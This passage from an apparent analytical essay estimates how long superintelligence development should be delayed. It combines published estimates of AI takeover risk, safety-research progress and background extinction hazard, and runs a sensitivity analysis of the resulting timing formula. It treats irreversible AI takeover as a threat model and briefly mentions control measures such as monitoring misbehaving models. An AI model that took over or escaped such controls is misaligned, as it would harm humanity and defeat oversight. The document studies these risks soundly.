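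It also gives little reason to expect the same rate in later years. Without a pause, the advocate expected a few months of work at the critical stage, with perhaps 7% of all effort going to safety. With a pause, there would be two years of work, with perhaps 70% going to safety. That is roughly a hundred times as much safety work (ten times the time and ten times the share of effort), and it halves the risk at best. If every tenfold increase in safety work cuts the risk by the same proportion, a third year would remove only about 6% of the remaining risk (calculated), whereas a constant γ of 35% would remove 30%.

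### The 75% and the 40%

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives the most explicit recent numbers for both p0 and γ. In it, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes ways to slow AI development in the United States. The paper's worked example starts when AI fully automates coding (the "Automated Coder" milestone) and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under a "safety case" regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk, the chance falls to around 40%.

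The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It doesn't say how much time the regime adds, but it wants the US to stay ahead and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. If the regime uses that whole year, going from 75% to 40% gives a γ of ln(0.75/0.40), or 63% a year.

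The example's figures may not fit a one-year delay. The group says that 40% corresponds to roughly 1% of risk a month for each of three companies. At exactly 1%, the combined risk from three companies would reach 40% in about 17 months, which is close to the full-speed duration, and almost 60% in the 30 months that a one-year delay implies (calculated). "Roughly 1%" might be a rounding of 0.6%, which would fit 30 months. Alternatively, much of the improvement might come from better precautions instead of extra time. The proposal lists several, such as AI designs whose reasoning people can follow, closer monitoring, and withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. A regime that made AI safer without delaying it at all could not be used to estimate γ.

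A second estimate from the same group covers a much longer delay. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that even if Plan A happens, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Reducing the risk from 75% to 15% over ten years gives a γ of only 16% a year.

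If progress had continued at 63% a year for ten years, the remaining risk would be 0.14%, about a hundredth of Kokotajlo's 15% (calculated). The average rate from 40% after one year to 15% after ten is 11%. The estimates therefore suggest that the first year of delay reduces risk far more than later ones. The comparison is rough, because "total catastrophe" may cover more than a takeover, and the 75% comes from a different document. But definitions would have to differ a great deal to explain a factor of a hundred.

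### Why a hazard multiplier of e^(−1.03) is not a γ of 1.03

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a more precise-looking number. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of the takeoff period in which a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later stage by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. The 1.03 describes how the hazard falls, so it can't be used as γ, which describes how the probability of catastrophe falls.

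The formula P = 1 − e^(−H) relates the probability P to H, the hazard added up over the whole takeoff. For a probability of 75%, H is 1.386. Multiplying by 0.356 gives 0.493, or a probability of 39%. The year of waiting adds 0.018 of hazard from the AI systems already in use, which raises the total to 0.511 and the probability to 40%. Someone who used 1.03 as γ would instead expect the probability to fall from 75% to 27% (calculated).

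The mistake matters less when the starting risk is low, because a small probability and its cumulative hazard are nearly equal. The table shows the calculated results of applying the same proportional cut in hazard to several starting risks. Gan also gives a risk of 10% for the second row.

| Risk at full speed | Risk after a one-year pause | Equivalent γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 40% | 63% a year |
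| 25% | 10.1% | 91% a year |
| 10% | 3.8% | 97% a year |
| 5% | 1.9% | 98% a year |

The same belief about safety research therefore gives different values of γ depending on how dangerous the transition is initially. When H is large, catastrophe is so likely that removing much of the hazard barely changes its probability. This is awkward for the basic model, which treats p0 and γ as separate inputs.

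The 0.018 is a hazard of about 1.8% for the year, 23 times the non-AI hazard derived from Ord (calculated), and it comes from AI that is already running during the delay. Much of it depends on Gan's assumption that half of the full-speed danger comes from having a model in use and half from building stronger ones. The 40% already includes this exposure, so adding it to δ would count it twice.

### A year of doing what?

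In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), the value of a year's pause depends heavily on how AI companies use their computing power. Normally 50% goes to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and the rest to serving customers. If companies use all of it to serve customers during a pause, safety knowledge grows at half its normal speed, because they still learn from the models they run. If they move the capability share to safety research instead, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as normal.

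If the risk starts at 75% and we ignore exposure during the pause, a one-year pause lowers it to 56% in the first case, 39% with the usual safety effort and 14% in the last. The corresponding values of γ are 29%, 66% and 169% a year (calculated). Two people who agree completely about how safety research works could therefore give estimates of γ that differ sixfold because they have different pauses in mind. An estimate of γ is incomplete without a description of who works on what during the delay.

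All these values come from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and calls this use of the 40% a modelling assumption. The resulting productivity, 0.086116 a month, has five significant digits but is derived from two round judgements. If safety research were a quarter less productive and nothing else changed, Gan's model would give a risk of 86% at full speed and 60% after the pause, which would lower γ from 63% to 36% (calculated).

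Gan states that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a third paper with the same calibration, describes its numbers as a scenario built from risk judgements, not as estimated probabilities. The AI Futures Project and the three Gan papers therefore count as one opinion about γ, even though the mathematics becomes more detailed.

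### Initial risk as of when, and of what?

The 75% is the risk from a takeoff that starts at Automated Coder, not from launching superintelligence today. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts for Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030. The 75% also assumes that safety work continues during the 18 months at full speed. According to Gan, Ryan Greenblatt gave the same figure on Redwood Research's blog in 2025, but for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. This difference matters because the model is about the value of safety effort.

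Gan also cites lower estimates. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25% in 2022, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers have been 5% to 10%. Such forecasts tend to understate p0 for two reasons. First, they include the chance that nobody builds the technology. If the chance of building it is 85%, an overall risk of 25% means a 29% risk if it is built. Second, they include the safety work that forecasters expect before the launch. If a forecaster expects a launch in ten years, with the risk falling by 10% a year until then, a 25% risk at launch corresponds to 68% today (calculated). Using 25% as p0 in the formula would count those ten years of safety work twice.

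The inputs must also measure the same kind of loss. The pause advocate gave a 30% chance of a takeover if transformative AI arrives, and a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. With an 85% chance that such AI arrives within 30 years, this gives an extinction risk of about 6%, close to the sceptic's 4%. Most of the apparent gap between 30% and 4% comes from comparing takeover with extinction. A takeover probability should be paired with a hazard like Ord's, which also counts permanent disasters that leave survivors, and an extinction probability with the tournament's hazard.

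The advocate treated a takeover as about as bad for people alive now as the death of 60% of humanity, since perhaps half would die and some survivors might be mistreated. On that weighting, a 30% takeover risk is equivalent to an 18% risk of everyone dying. If a year of delay does as much harm as the deaths of 0.5% of people, it is worthwhile when it lowers the takeover risk by more than 0.5/0.6, or 0.83 percentage points. That is 1/36 of the starting risk (calculated); the advocate's figure was about 1/40.

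### The inputs side by side

Only one of the published values in the table, the limit on natural extinction, rests mainly on observation. The others are judgements or were fitted to judgements.

| Author and date | Original estimate | Converted value | Not supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019 | Natural extinction almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, probably below 1 in 87,000 | Natural part of δ below 0.007%, probably below 0.0011% | Human-made hazards, p0, γ |
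| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 over a century, including 1 in 10 from AI | δ = 0.077% | p0 for a launch today, γ |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% extinction by 2100, 0.38% from AI | δ = 0.008% | p0 for a launch today, γ |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% extinction by 2100, 3% from AI | δ = 0.040% | p0 for a launch today, γ |
| Pause sceptic, undated | A one-year pause would not meaningfully reduce a 4% risk | p0 = 4% | A number for γ, δ |
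| Pause advocate, undated | A two-year pause cuts a 30% takeover risk by a half or a third | p0 = 30%, γ = 35% or 20% | Extinction hazard while waiting |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 75% at full speed, about 40% under a safety-case regime | p0 = 75%, γ = 63% if the regime adds a year | Length of the delay, δ |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | About 15% under Plan A | γ = 16% from 75% over ten years | Risk without the plan, δ |
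| Gan, 2026 | A year of research multiplies later hazard by 0.36 | γ = 63% from 75%, including exposure during the pause | An independent p0, non-AI hazard |

No author in the table supplies all three inputs, so every run of the formula on these views combines inputs from more than one author, and no single author has endorsed the resulting delay. Authors who worry about AI have thought hard about p0 and sometimes about γ, but mostly leave out the danger of waiting. Authors who study the other dangers give no rate of safety progress.

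### Five complete input sets

The following sets are complete, and the brackets mark each value that comes from outside the view named in the first column.

| Set | Loss that counts | δ, per year | p0 | γ, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause sceptic | Extinction | 0.040% (borrowed from tournament experts) | 4% | 1% (assumed) |
| Two-year pause | Existential catastrophe | 0.077% (borrowed from Ord) | 30% | 35% |
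| Safety-case regime | Existential catastrophe | 0.077% (borrowed from Ord) | 75% | 63% (assumes a one-year delay) |
| Plan A | Existential catastrophe | 0.077% (borrowed from Ord) | 75% (borrowed from the safety-case example) | 16% (calculated with the borrowed p0) |
| People alive now | Individual death | 2.5% (borrowed from Bostrom) | 30% (borrowed from the pause advocate) | 35% (borrowed from the pause advocate) |

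The sceptic's 1% is the weakest number in the table because it stands in for the phrase "not meaningfully". It would lower a 4% risk to 3.96% in a year, too small a change to detect, but 0.1% or 2% would fit the sceptic's words about as well.

The set of inputs for people alive now differs from the set for the two-year pause only in its hazard, so comparing them shows the effect of the choice of loss alone. To keep the hazard as the only difference, the 30% stays unchanged, as though a takeover killed everyone. The advocate's own weighting would lower the 30% to 18%, and using the share of people who actually die each year would lower the hazard to 0.8%.

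The safety-case regime and Plan A differ only in γ. Both count time from the start of the takeoff, so any delay they produce comes on top of the years before Automated Coder. In the safety-case set, the 63% accounts for the danger from AI in use during the first year, so Ord's hazard adds only dangers from other sources. The set extends the same pace of progress beyond that year, although Kokotajlo's 15% suggests progress would slow sharply.

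## Running the contrasting sets: from months to decades

The basic formula gives a recommended wait of between four and 32 years, depending on which of the five input sets is used. The table's last three columns are calculated from the rounded inputs using κ = δ/γ, p* = δ/(δ + γ) and t* = ln(p0/p*)/γ.

| Set | δ, per year | γ, per year | p0 | κ | p* | t* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
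| Pause sceptic | 0.040% | 1% | 4% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.9 years |
| Two-year pause | 0.077% | 35% | 30% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 14 years |
| Safety-case regime | 0.077% | 63% | 75% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 10 years |
| Plan A | 0.077% | 16% | 75% | 0.48% | 0.48% | 32 years |
| People alive now | 2.5% | 35% | 30% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 4.3 years |

For all three sets that come from actual proposals, the model gives a longer delay than the one proposed. The two-year pause becomes 14 years, the safety-case regime's one year (if it adds a year at all) becomes ten, and Plan A's ten years become 32.

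Much of that extra time is extrapolated. The pause advocate's estimate covers only two of the 14 years, the safety-case example one of the ten, and Kokotajlo's forecast ten of the 32. For the remaining years, the formula assumes that safety work keeps cutting the risk by the same proportion each year, which nobody in the table claimed. It also leaves out whatever limits the authors had in mind, such as a rival country catching up.

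### Two rows in full

The two-year pause and the set for people alive now share an initial risk of 30% and a progress rate of 35%. For the pause, with Ord's hazard, the working is:

κ = 0.00077/0.35 = 0.0022

p* = 0.00077/(0.00077 + 0.35) = 0.0022

t* = ln(0.30/0.0022)/0.35 = 4.92/0.35, or about 14 years

For people alive now, only the hazard changes:

κ = 0.025/0.35 = 0.071

p* = 0.025/(0.025 + 0.35) = 0.067

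t* = ln(0.30/0.067)/0.35 = 1.50/0.35, or 4.3 years

The second hazard is 32 times the first and raises the stopping risk about thirtyfold, yet the delay falls only to about a third of its length, because it depends on the logarithm of the stopping risk. At 35% a year, the risk takes two years to halve. A thirtyfold difference in the stopping risk is about five halvings, so the higher hazard shortens the delay by just under ten years.

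In the second row, using Bostrom's own formula lengthens the delay by only a month. Replacing his 2.5% with 0.8%, the share of people who actually die each year, lengthens it from 4.3 years to 7.4 (calculated).

### What would make ten years right for Plan A

On Kokotajlo's figures, the risk is still 15% when Plan A ends. Under the formula, the delay continues for another 22 years, until the risk falls to 0.48%. Stopping at 15% would be right only if at least one of the other inputs were quite different. If safety work still cut the risk by 16% a year, the background hazard would have to be 2.8% a year, or 37 times Ord's. If Ord's hazard is right, safety progress would have to slow to 0.44% a year by the tenth year (calculated).

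A sharp slowdown is plausible. But Bostrom's death rate is also close to the required hazard, and putting it in the Plan A row gives a delay of 10.7 years (calculated). The match may well be a coincidence. Even so, someone who counts only people alive now could accept the plan's length on the same estimates that would lead someone concerned with extinction to triple it.

### The sceptic's four years

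It looks odd that someone who doubts the value of a pause should get a delay of almost four years. The result depends entirely on the 1% that stands in for "not meaningfully". Waiting pays at the outset only if

γ > δ(1 − p0)/p0

which for this set is 0.96% a year. The assumed 1% is just above that. At 0.1%, the formula recommends launching now, and at 2% it recommends waiting 36 years (calculated).

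The borrowed hazard matters just as much. Replacing the tournament experts' 0.040% with Ord's 0.077% cuts the delay to zero, while using the superforecasters' 0.008% raises it to 162 years (calculated). So we can't infer from this row how long the sceptic ought to wait. Waiting the 3.9 years also makes very little difference, raising the chance of success from 96.000% to 96.003%.

### Wider extremes

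The published inputs allow more extreme combinations than the five sets. The lowest hazards are the upper bounds on natural extinction in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has. With this hazard, and an initial risk and a progress rate of 10% each, the model gives a delay of 49 years.

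A less demanding standard of proof lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000 and lengthens the delay to 68 years. The two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000, which gives a delay of 91 years (calculated). Each tenfold cut in the hazard adds 23 years.

These are upper limits on the hazard, so the delays are minimums. They apply only if people first remove the human-made dangers without using superintelligence.

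Our survival record may be biased, because only a species that has survived long enough to do science can examine its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias. If scientific ability arises by chance in a single step, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however rare that step is. A twofold error would shorten these delays by seven years (calculated). The record would be useless only if scientific ability took a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop, which they consider implausible.

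The other extreme combines high initial risk with very fast progress. With an initial risk of 75% and a γ of 1.03, the delay is 6.5 years at a hazard of 0.1% and 3.4 years at 2.5%. The 25-fold increase in hazard only roughly halves the delay, because risk falls so quickly that waiting a few more years makes the launch much safer.

Gan intends 1.03 to act on cumulative hazard, so it is not strictly a γ. Applied as Gan intends, it makes the best delay ln(1.03 × 1.386/δ)/1.03. The two results rise to 7.1 and 3.9 years, so treating 1.03 as a γ understates each delay by about seven months (calculated).

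Gan's model of competing AI companies gives some idea of what else the basic formula leaves out. In it, three companies adopt the common pace of research that maximises their joint payoff, discounted at 3% a year. This discounting has the same mathematical form as a background hazard of 3%, since each multiplies the value of success after t years by e^(−0.03t). The best pace lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69, a delay of 4.3 years, and leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe. With δ = 3%, γ = 1.03 and p0 = 75%, the basic formula gives a delay of 3.2 years and a launch risk of 2.8% (calculated).

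Judged by Gan's model, the formula's delay is therefore about a year too short and its remaining risk is too low, though this is a decent result for a formula with three inputs. One reason for the difference is that Gan's companies run dangerous systems throughout the takeoff, whereas in the basic model all the danger comes from a single launch.

### The same inputs on a grid

The named sets differ in several inputs at once, so they don't clearly show the effect of each rate. The next table holds the initial risk at 20% and varies the other two inputs. The entries are calculated delays in years.

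| Background hazard, δ | γ = 1% | γ = 10% | γ = 50% | γ = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 301 | 53 | 13.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 30 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 0 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

When safety work is slow, the choice of hazard can change the recommendation from launching today to waiting three centuries. The recommended delays for very fast work all fall between two and eight years, so people who expect rapid safety progress can disagree about the hazard by a factor of 250 and still recommend dates within six years of each other.

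The first two rows correspond to the two sides of an online exchange about acceptable risk. One participant gave 0.1% as the risk worth accepting to avoid a year's delay. Another replied that no government would knowingly accept so much, and that societies would endorse something closer to 0.01%. The first answered that governments already seem to accept large nuclear risks that they could reduce at some cost. If each figure is used as δ, the resulting delays differ by 23 years at 10% progress and by 2.3 years at 100%.

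The delay of zero at 2.5% hazard and 10% progress is a borderline case, because the stopping risk there is exactly 20%. With 11% progress, the delay would be about eight months (calculated).

### What the hazard-to-progress ratio settles

Three cells in the grid have a κ of 1%, but their delays are 301, 30 and 3 years. κ is a ratio of hazard and progress, which are both rates per year, so the years cancel out. κ and p0 alone therefore can't determine the length of the delay.

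They do determine how far the risk has to fall. The stopping risk is κ/(1 + κ), and the number of times that the risk must shrink by a factor of e (about 2.72) is

n = ln[p0(1 + κ)/κ]

The delay is then n/γ. If κ is 1% and the initial risk is 20%, the stopping risk is 0.99% and n is 3.0. Each shrinkage takes 100 years at 1% progress a year, ten years at 10% and one year at 100%, which explains the three delays.

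κ and p0 also fix the overall chance of success, which is 96.1% in all three cells (calculated). The slower projects spend more years exposed to a proportionally lower hazard, so the total danger of the wait is the same. About 3 points of the shortfall come from the wait and 1 point from the launch. The survival objective rates the three plans equally, although nobody alive today could expect to see how the 301-year plan turned out.

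Two governments might therefore agree on κ, and so on the risk at which to launch, yet expect to reach that level of risk centuries apart. This disagreement would matter a great deal if a treaty had to name a launch date, but not if it only had to state the launch criterion and the governments could measure the risk.

Gan similarly separates the size of the task from the speed of the work in an analysis of caps on monthly risk. In the calibrated scenario, the most capable model's hazard must fall by a factor of 57 to meet the cap, a drop of 4.05 in its natural logarithm. Devoting all computing power to safety research lowers that logarithm by 0.236 a month, so meeting the cap takes at least 17.2 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take at least 34 months (calculated).

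Gan's cap stays where it is when research turns out to be slow, whereas the stopping risk in the basic model rises.

### Why faster research can lengthen the wait

The delay first rises and then falls as safety work speeds up. Faster progress lowers the stopping risk, which lengthens the delay, but it also brings the risk down to that level sooner, which shortens it. At an initial risk of 20% and a hazard of 0.1%, waiting is pointless below 0.4% progress a year. The delay is 36 years at 0.5% progress and 79 years at 1%, then falls to 72 years at 2%, 46 at 5% and 30 at 10% (calculated).

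When progress is just fast enough to make waiting worthwhile, the stopping risk is only slightly below the initial risk. Somewhat faster progress lowers the stopping risk considerably, but the risk still falls slowly, so the additional reduction takes decades. Once progress is fast, speeding it up further also lowers the stopping risk, but the total delay shortens because the faster decline saves more time than reaching the lower level adds.

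To find the turning point, differentiate t* with respect to γ:

dt*/dγ = (1/γ)·[1/(δ + γ) − t*]

Inside the brackets, 1/(δ + γ) comes from the lower stopping risk, and t* comes from the quicker descent. The delay therefore grows with γ as long as it is shorter than 1/(δ + γ), and it peaks at

t* = 1/(δ + γ)

In the example, the peak comes at a progress rate of 1.16% a year, with a delay of 80 years.

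Bostrom reports the same pattern, with the longest delays at intermediate-to-slow rates of progress. He notes an exception in his own model, where never launching is best if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. The basic model has no such exception, because under a constant hazard even an extremely risky launch is better than waiting for ever.

Gan finds that the amount of hazard removed by one more month of delay similarly rises and then falls as research becomes more productive. Each month removes a larger share of the remaining hazard, but less hazard remains. The three companies that choose a common pace are well past the peak. If research becomes 25% more productive, they speed up, raising the share of computing power they use to make models more capable from 0.06% to 0.22%. Their risk still falls, from 5.8% to 4.9%.

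### A ceiling that no rate of progress can lift

Since the delay has a peak, each combination of hazard and initial risk has a longest possible optimal delay, whatever the speed of safety work. At the peak, δt* equals the stopping risk. Substituting this into the formula for the falling risk gives

p0 = δt*·e^(1 − δt*)

For an initial risk of 20%, the solution is δt* = 0.08, so the ceiling is about 0.08/δ. That is 80 years at a hazard of 0.1%, but only 3.2 years at 2.5%. At the higher hazard, no estimate of how quickly safety research works could justify a ten-year delay.

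The reason is that another year's wait must still be worthwhile at the end of the delay, and a risk that falls exponentially can't keep falling quickly for long. After t years, it can be falling by at most p0/(e·t) a year. Faster research would already have removed most of the risk, and slower research would never have reached that pace. For a 20% initial risk, research can remove at most about 0.09 percentage points a year after 80 years, which only just covers the cost of waiting at a hazard of 0.1%. At a hazard of 2.5%, waiting costs about 2.3 points a year, which no rate of progress can match after 3.2 years.

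The next table gives the ceiling for other initial risks. The second column shows the launch risk at the ceiling, which is the same for every hazard (calculated).

| Initial risk | Risk at launch | Ceiling, δ = 0.1% | Ceiling, δ = 1% | Ceiling, δ = 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 1.5% | 15 years | 1.5 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 3.8% | 38 years | 3.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 20% | 8.0% | 80 years | 8.0 years | 3.2 years |
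| 30% | 12.5% | 125 years | 12.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 50% | 23% | 232 years | 23 years | 9.3 years |
| 75% | 42% | 420 years | 42 years | 17 years |

These ceilings are lower than the general limit of (1/δ)·ln[1/(1 − p0)], which is 223 years at a 20% risk and a 0.1% hazard. They apply only when the risk falls by the same proportion each year.

The last column largely explains why Bostrom finds that most delays are under ten years. If future years count in full, a delay of ten years or more is impossible at his death rate unless the initial risk is above 50%. (His own formula gives a slightly higher maximum delay at 50% risk, 9.6 years.) Discounting later life-years raises the maximum, so his tables can include delays of several decades at the same death rate.

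The set for people alive now gives a delay of 4.3 years, close to its maximum of 5.0. New evidence about safety research could shorten that delay to nothing but could add at most about eight months. The set for the two-year pause has the same initial risk and rate of progress, but Ord's hazard gives it a maximum of 162 years (calculated). Its 14-year delay could therefore become much longer if new evidence showed that research is slower than the advocate thinks.

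The equation for the ceiling also gives the smallest initial risk that could justify a proposed delay. For a ten-year delay, this minimum is 2% with Ord's hazard, 25% with a hazard of 1% and 53% with Bostrom's death rate (calculated). In another online debate, a participant granted for the sake of argument that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts extinction risk by more than one percentage point, but still thought that a delay of about ten years before building wildly superhuman AI probably made sense.

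In the basic model, that position requires an initial risk of roughly 25% or more. The participant also hoped to use weaker, controlled AI systems to reduce deaths in the meantime. If they halved the hazard to 0.5%, an initial risk of 13% could be enough (calculated).

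## Finding which input causes most of the spread

The recommended delays run from zero to several centuries, so it helps to know which of the three inputs causes most of that spread. Funding research on either of the others would leave the recommended delay almost as uncertain as before.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the uncertainty in a model's result comes from each input. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the result is, and complain that most scientists conflate the two. The usual methods can disagree about which input of the basic model matters most, and the most popular method can give a badly wrong answer.

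### Slopes at a single point

The quickest method is to differentiate the formula for the delay. Because the published inputs differ by large factors, it makes sense to measure changes in the natural logarithm of each input. One unit then means multiplying the input by 2.72, and the slopes are

∂t*/∂ln δ = −1/(δ + γ)

∂t*/∂ln p0 = 1/γ

∂t*/∂ln γ = 1/(δ + γ) − t*

With a hazard of 0.1%, an initial risk of 20% and safety progress (γ) of 10% a year, the delay is 30.1 years and the slopes are −9.9, 10 and −20.2 years respectively (calculated). Raising γ by a tenth, to 11%, therefore shortens the delay by about 1.9 years. Raising either of the other inputs by a tenth changes it by about one year.

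The slopes for δ and γ always add up to −t*, because doubling both rates halves the delay. Adding the slopes is a way to check the algebra.

At this point γ matters about twice as much as δ or p0. The next table repeats the calculation with γ at 1% (calculated).

| Safety progress | Delay | Slope for δ | Slope for p0 | Slope for γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% a year | 30.1 years | −9.9 | +10.0 | −20.2 |
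| 1% a year | 78.8 years | −90.9 | +100.0 | +12.1 |

In the second row γ has the smallest slope, and the sign has changed, because 1% lies on the other side of the peak in the delay. Both rows are correct, but each applies only near the input values used to calculate it. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) calls this local sensitivity and contrasts it with global sensitivity, which covers the whole range of the inputs.

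Slopes are least informative where the model gives a delay of zero. With a hazard of 1%, a progress rate of 1% and an initial risk of 20%, all three slopes are zero because a small change in any input leaves the delay at zero. But cutting the hazard to 0.1% would raise the delay to 79 years.

A slope also doesn't reflect how uncertain the input is. If researchers knew γ to within 10% but δ only to within a factor of ten, the delay would be uncertain by about two years because of γ and by about 23 years because of δ (calculated), even though γ has the steeper slope.

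### One input at a time

To account for uncertainty, most modellers choose a low and a high value for each input. They move one input at a time between these values, hold the others at a base case, and draw the resulting range of outputs as a bar. They put the longest bar on top, which makes the chart look like a funnel and gives the tornado diagram its name.

Varying one input at a time is common in research on a closely related problem. Real options models put a value on the freedom to delay or change an investment, and many calculate the best date to invest. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 journal articles on real options and found that 66% used this method, while only four used global methods. Their search found only articles that mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, so practice in the rest of the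 field is unlikely to be better.

In the timing model, a bar can exclude the base case. A hazard of 2.5%, progress (γ) of 10% a year and an initial risk of 50% give a delay of 9.2 years. Lowering γ to 1% gives a delay of zero, and raising it to 100% gives 3.0 years. The bar for γ therefore runs from zero to 3.0 years, well short of the base case. A few more values of γ show why (calculated).

| Safety progress, γ | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
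| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay in years | 0 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 3.0 |

The base case is near the top of the curve, and the two ends of the range are on either side. γ can change the delay by nine years, but someone who saw only the bar would think it hardly matters. Kozlova and Yeomans point out that a tornado diagram cannot detect nonlinear relationships because it uses only two values per input. Spider diagrams plot more values, but they change every input by the same percentages. That suits these inputs poorly, because a hazard may be uncertain by a factor of a hundred while an initial risk of 50% can at most double.

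A second problem is that the bars depend on the values at which the other inputs are held, and adding more values along each line would not fix this. The next table uses an initial risk of 20%, progress of 10% a year and two different base hazards (calculated).

| Input and its range | Delays, base hazard 0.1% | Delays, base hazard 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ, 1% to 100% | 5.3 to 78.8 years | 0 to 3.0 years |
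| δ, 0.01% to 1% | 7.9 to 53.0 years | 7.9 to 53.0 years |
| p0, 5% to 80% | 16.2 to 43.9 years | 0 to 21.7 years |

γ has the longest bar at the lower base hazard and the shortest at the higher one, even though the input ranges are the same in both columns. An author can therefore make safety research the largest or smallest source of uncertainty by choosing the base case.

### The corners of the cube

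Bars also leave out most of the possible combinations of inputs. If the three ranges are the sides of a cube with the base case in the centre, moving one input to the end of its range reaches the middle of a face but never an edge or a corner. Saltelli and colleagues point out that these points all lie on a sphere that just fits inside the cube and fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and one-at-a-time runs explore only part of the sphere. The argument goes back to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), which offered it as a "possibly definitive argument" against varying one input at a time.

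With a low, middle and high value for each of three inputs to the timing model, the one-at-a-time method tests seven of the 27 combinations. At the lower base hazard, the longest delay it finds is 79 years. The longest delay among all 27 is 439 years, which occurs when the hazard is lowest, safety work is slowest and the initial risk is highest.

Saltelli and colleagues give several reasons why modellers keep changing one input at a time, and some are sensible. Modellers trust their base case and don't want to stray far from it, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change together. Also, if only one input has changed, any change in the result must have come from that input. This last reason is correct, but knowing what each input does separately is enough only when the effects simply add together.

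In the basic model, the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. The delay equals n/γ, where n is the required number of 2.72-fold reductions in risk and γ is the rate of progress, so any change in n has ten times the effect when γ is 1% as when it is 10%. Kozlova and Yeomans make the same point about price times quantity, the most ordinary calculation in their field.

### All 27 combinations

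The alternative for a model this small is to run every combination of inputs. The next table shows the calculated delays in years for hazards of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, progress rates of 1%, 10% and 100%, and initial risks of 5%, 20% and 80%.

| Hazard, δ | Initial risk, p0 | γ = 1% | γ = 10% | γ = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 5% | 161.9 | 39.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.01% | 20% | 300.6 | 53.0 | 7.6 |
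| 0.01% | 80% | 439.2 | 66.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0 | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 78.8 | 30.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 217.5 | 43.9 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 20% | 0 | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 80% | 47.0 | 21.7 | 4.4 |
| Average | | 138.3 | 31.0 | 5.3 |

The mean of all 27 delays is 58.2 years. Their variance, a measure of spread, is the average of the squared distances from that mean. It is 10,609 square years, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 103 years.

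Variance is measured in square years, which are hard to interpret, but it splits exactly into one part for each input alone, one for each pair of inputs, and one for all three together. Sobol′ defines a model's sensitivity to an input, or to a combination of inputs, as the corresponding part divided by the total variance. These shares are never negative, and they add up to 100%.

The part that belongs to γ alone comes from the three column averages. If γ had no effect of its own, they would all be 58.2 years. Their squared distances from it are:

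(138.3 − 58.2)² = 6,421

(31.0 − 58.2)² = 741

(5.3 − 58.2)² = 2,799

The mean of the three squares, calculated from unrounded averages, is 3,320. Dividing by 10,609 gives 31%, which is the main effect of γ. Saltelli and colleagues explain this in plain language as the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if we could learn the true value of γ and fix it there.

Two inputs interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Averaged over the initial risks, cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.01% lengthens the delay by 285 years when progress is 1% a year, but only by 4.6 years when it is 100% (calculated), so no single number describes the effect of the hazard. The variance of the nine averages for the combinations of δ and γ is 77% of the total. Subtracting the 31% for γ alone and the 20% for δ alone leaves 26% for the interaction.

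The same steps give the rest of the shares (calculated).

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| γ alone | 31% |
| δ alone | 20% |
| p0 alone | 8% |
| δ with γ | 26% |
| γ with p0 | 10% |
| δ with p0 | 2% |
| All three together | 3% |

The interaction between hazard and progress is larger than the main effect of the hazard. Together, the main effects account for only 59% of the variance. Sobol′ warns against ranking inputs by their main effects when these add up to much less than 100%. In his example, two inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements, and each may have a small effect by itself even though the compounds that contain both are important.

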